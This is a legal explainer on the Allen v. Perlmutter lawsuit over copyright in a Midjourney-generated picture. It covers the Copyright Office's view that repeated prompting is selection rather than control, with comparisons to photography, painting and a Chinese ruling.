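In the court case *Allen v. Perlmutter*, the artist Jason Allen and the US Copyright Office disagree about what his at least 624 tries at one picture show. Allen used Midjourney to make the picture, *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won a prize at the Colorado State Fair. The Office, headed by Shira Perlmutter, refused to register the whole picture as his work because, in its view, he had chosen most of what was in it without controlling it. US copyright depends on who decided how a work looks or sounds, so lawyers have had to separate control from selection.

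### What the 624 prompts did

Allen applied for registration in September 2022 without mentioning AI. The U.S. Copyright Office learned about Midjourney from the press and asked how he had made the picture. The Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) summarises his answers. He entered prompts at least 624 times, and each time Midjourney returned a grid of four pictures, about 2,500 in all. He chose one, used the "variations" command to get four similar pictures, and accepted one of those. Then he enlarged it and corrected flaws in Photoshop.

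The Office was willing to consider registering Allen's own changes if he disclaimed the part Midjourney generated, but he declined. The Office refused the application in December 2022 and upheld the refusal twice in 2023, according to the timeline in McBrayer's *Generative AI, Human Inputs, and Copyright Protection*. Allen sued in September 2024.

According to *Filling the Gap Left by Thaler* (2025), a legal article, Allen says he used prompts to choose the colours, style and era, to ask for women in Victorian dresses performing opera, and to put space helmets on them. He also used them to add a stage, an audience and a window onto the world outside. The Illusion of More's *USCO Issues 2nd Report on Artificial Intelligence* reports that he maintains these were deliberate steps towards a picture he had in mind and were nothing like rolling dice.

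The Copyright Office compares Allen to a collector who gives a painter general directions and looks at several attempts before accepting one. It says that nothing in the record indicates that the first 623 prompts influenced how Midjourney processed the 624th. It argues that at each stage Allen could only accept the whole picture or reject it and try again.

Even if Midjourney kept no memory of earlier prompts, Allen could see what each prompt produced and adjust the next one. People in copying experiments do write better prompts with practice. The "variations" command also let him steer by choosing a picture to vary, which is more than accepting or rejecting each result.

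Nobody can tell how far Allen steered, because he would not disclose his prompts. He said that would be like explaining a magic trick. With the prompts and the discarded pictures, one could check whether the helmets appeared when he asked for them. If he had relied on selection alone, each yes/no feature that comes out right half the time would have doubled the number of draws needed, so 2,500 pictures would have been enough for roughly eleven such features. An opera scene with costumes, an audience and a window surely has more than eleven features that matter, so Allen's prompts must have settled some of them or he must have left some to Midjourney, and probably both.

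The Office didn't have Allen's prompts, so it relied on Midjourney's documentation and on other people's results. Twelve pictures from the prompt "celadon owl pitcher" differed in shape, shade and eye colour. This is weak evidence that Midjourney fails to follow instructions, since the prompt doesn't mention eyes. Another user asked for a happy white bunny with low ears. Several of the four bunnies had high ears, one was missing an ear and at least one looked unhappy. This is better evidence of poor control, because the user had specified those features. Midjourney also warned that asking for a party with "no cake" would probably produce a cake.

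### Prompts, drawings and later edits

Copyright covers the expression of an idea but not the idea itself. Anyone may use the idea of a fox in a rowing boat, while the lines and colours of a particular drawing are expression. In *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (January 2025), the U.S. Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone do not give users enough control to be authors, at least with the technology then generally available. It accepted that a very detailed prompt might contain the expression a user wants, but said that such prompts "do not control how the AI system processes them" (quoted in Law360's *AI Art Needs Human Input For Copyrights, Gov't Report Says*).

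As an example, the Office used a picture Google's Gemini made of a cat smoking a pipe and reading a newspaper. *Red Teaming AI Copyright with Art* (Boucher, 2025) notes that Gemini ignored some of the instructions and added a human hand that nobody had asked for.

In the Office's view, revising the prompt makes no difference. Authors Alliance's *Copyrightability and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) quotes the Office describing this as "re-rolling" the dice. The user gets more outputs to select from but no more control, and the final picture reflects "the user’s acceptance of the AI system’s interpretation". The Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* (2025) explains that the Office also likened claims based on repeated prompting to the "sweat of the brow" theory, which held that hard work alone could earn copyright. The Supreme Court rejected that theory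 in 1991.

Other ways of working with a generator can earn copyright. The table applies the Office's position to the party invitation.

| What the host does | What the host's copyright can cover |
|---|---|
| Types a prompt and keeps the first picture | Nothing in the picture |
| Revises the prompt 600 times and keeps one picture | Nothing in the picture |
| Uploads a drawing of a fox for the system to work from | Whatever remains recognisable from the drawing |
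| Repaints the sky by hand afterwards | The new sky, if it is creative enough |
| Marks the sky and has the system redo only that region | Depends on the case |
| Arranges several generated pictures with a story | The story and the arrangement, but not the pictures |

The last row follows the Office's decision on *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book by Kristina Kashtanova, who used "hundreds or thousands" of prompts to make the pictures in Midjourney. The Office registered the text and the way Kashtanova selected and arranged the pictures, but not the pictures themselves. So selection can count as authorship when someone builds a larger work from several items, but not when they choose a single finished item. Allen conceded in his motion that picking up a shell on a beach may not make someone its owner.

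A more recent lawsuit tests the rule about a user's own material. Ankit Sahni photographed a sunset over a building and had AI software redo it in the style of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*. The Office refused to register the result, and Sahni sued in May 2026. IP & Media Law Updates' *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026) notes that Sahni may have a stronger case than Allen, because his photograph is still visible in the output and it is unclear what he would have to disclaim.

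### Photographers, painters and revised prompts

Photographers often take hundreds of frames and can still copyright the one they keep. Allen argues that courts have never required them to control specific results. In the leading case, from 1884, the Supreme Court upheld the copyright in a portrait of Oscar Wilde because the photographer had posed Wilde, selected the costume and arranged the light.

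On the Office's reasoning, Allen's request for Victorian dresses and space helmets differs from the photographer's selection of costumes because the photographer chose the actual clothes, whereas Allen named a kind of dress and Midjourney decided what each one looked like. The Office adds that photographers don't own everything in the frame. In a 2013 case about a picture of a father carrying his daughter, a court held that copyright did not cover the piggyback pose, their clothing or the church behind them.

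This answers the point about choosing among many frames. Each frame already contains the photographer's decisions about where to stand and when to press the shutter, so the copyright doesn't depend on which frame the photographer later chooses. But those decisions can be very small. Authors Alliance cites an example from the Office's manual in which ten members of a photography club photograph the Washington Monument on the same afternoon. Some of the pictures are remarkably similar, and the Office would register all ten. A long prompt may well involve more thought than one of those photographs, though the Office would reply that thought counts only if it determines what appears in the picture.

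Chance also plays a part in painting, since Jackson Pollock could not have known exactly where every drop of paint he dripped or splashed would land. The Office replied that he still chose the colours, the number of layers and the placement of each addition, and carried out those choices with his own body. According to the Copyright Alliance, the Office gave a similar answer about a wild animal that wanders into a photograph, saying that some randomness doesn't remove authorship because what matters is "the degree of human control, rather than the predictability of the outcome".

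Control and predictability can each exist without the other. Locking the seed makes the host's fox predictable without adding to what the host has decided about it. Pollock decided a great deal about his painting even though the drops were unpredictable.

This distinction also weakens one of the Office's arguments against Allen, which treats the variety of pictures from a single prompt as a sign that the user lacks control. Some newer image models produce much the same picture whatever the seed, but that doesn't give their users more control. A better test would be to change one detail of the prompt and see whether the picture changes to match.

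The comparison with dice is least convincing for revised prompts. Pressing "generate again" rolls the same die, but adding "space helmets" after seeing bare heads changes the odds, which is steering. Sookman (2025), in *Understanding the Copyrightability of AI*, objects to the Office's "categorical rejection" of the possibility that prompting could amount to authorship.

The Office can accept that revised prompts change the odds and still deny that Allen is the author, since someone who commissions a painting also changes the odds by asking for helmets, without becoming its author. The dispute is over how much of the image a person has to determine. If a prompt specified where every figure stood and where every shadow fell, a reliable system would have little left to fill in, and it would be odd to call that prompt a mere idea. The Office left room for this when it said that tools offering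 more control might justify a different conclusion, as National Law Review's *USCO Releases Part 2 of its Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes.

Such tools may already exist. The Office says in its brief that Allen's case does not concern the models released since early 2025, which can edit an existing picture from plain instructions. Users of those models no longer have to accept or reject the whole picture, so a ruling about the 2022 version of Midjourney that Allen used may not settle much about current models.

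### A different answer in Beijing

In November 2023, the Beijing Internet Court reached the opposite result in *Li v. Liu*. The creator had used more than 150 prompts and later adjustments to make a picture with Stable Diffusion. The court treated the prompts as evidence of control and creativity, and described the process as a person using a tool. It held that such pictures qualify for copyright if they reflect people's "original intellectual investment".

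The Chinese court asked whether the person's thought showed in the picture, while the Office asks who determined the picture's expressive elements. Repeated prompting can pass the first test but fail the second, so the two decisions don't necessarily reflect different beliefs about how image generators work. Under the law in a few other places, including the United Kingdom, someone can hold copyright in a computer-generated work because they caused its creation.

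### Waiting for a ruling

In August 2025, Allen asked the Colorado court to decide the case without a trial, and the Office made the same request in January 2026. The Artificial Inventor Project, which publishes the filings, lists Allen's reply of 27 February 2026 as the last. The case was still pending on 28 May, according to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office’s Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026). McBrayer had expected a ruling in the second or third quarter of 2026, but none appears to have been published.

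Even if Allen wins, the ruling might not establish that prompting is authorship. He sued under a law that lets courts overturn an agency's decision if it is arbitrary or contrary to law. The Office argues that if it lost, the court could only tell it to reconsider the application. The Supreme Court is also unlikely to settle the matter soon. In March 2026 it declined to hear *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, in which a lower court had ruled that a machine can't be an author but had not decided how much a human must contribute.

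### Authorship and getting what you wanted

Allen's lawyer told the Office that the picture he accepted was "similar to what he intended to create". The Office doesn't need to dispute this, because a painter is still the author of a portrait even if it is exactly what the collector had hoped for.

The legal test is stricter than a test of intent in one way. The Office points out that Allen did not claim to have specified the number of people, the colours of particular dresses or the position of the lights. Those details weaken his claim to authorship, because someone or something else decided them. They may not show that Midjourney failed to capture his intent, since he may not have cared how many people were in the scene, and a generator can give users everything they wanted while deciding details they were happy to leave open.

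The Office also infers too much from the number of prompts. It argues that repeated prompting shows that users don't determine what the system produces and have to keep trying until something is acceptable. Poor control would explain 624 attempts, but so would very high standards or an idea that developed along the way. The prize is also poor evidence of how well Midjourney followed Allen's requests. IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025) quotes his motion, which cites the award to show that the picture was not "garden variety". But the award was for the finished picture, so it doesn't show how closely the 2,500 or so earlier pictures matched what he asked for.

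Copyright can also cover work that turned out badly. A photographer owns the copyright in a portrait even if it disappoints both the photographer and the sitter. If the host uploads a drawing of a fox and the system puts it under a pink sky with no room for the address, the host can still claim copyright in whatever remains of the drawing.
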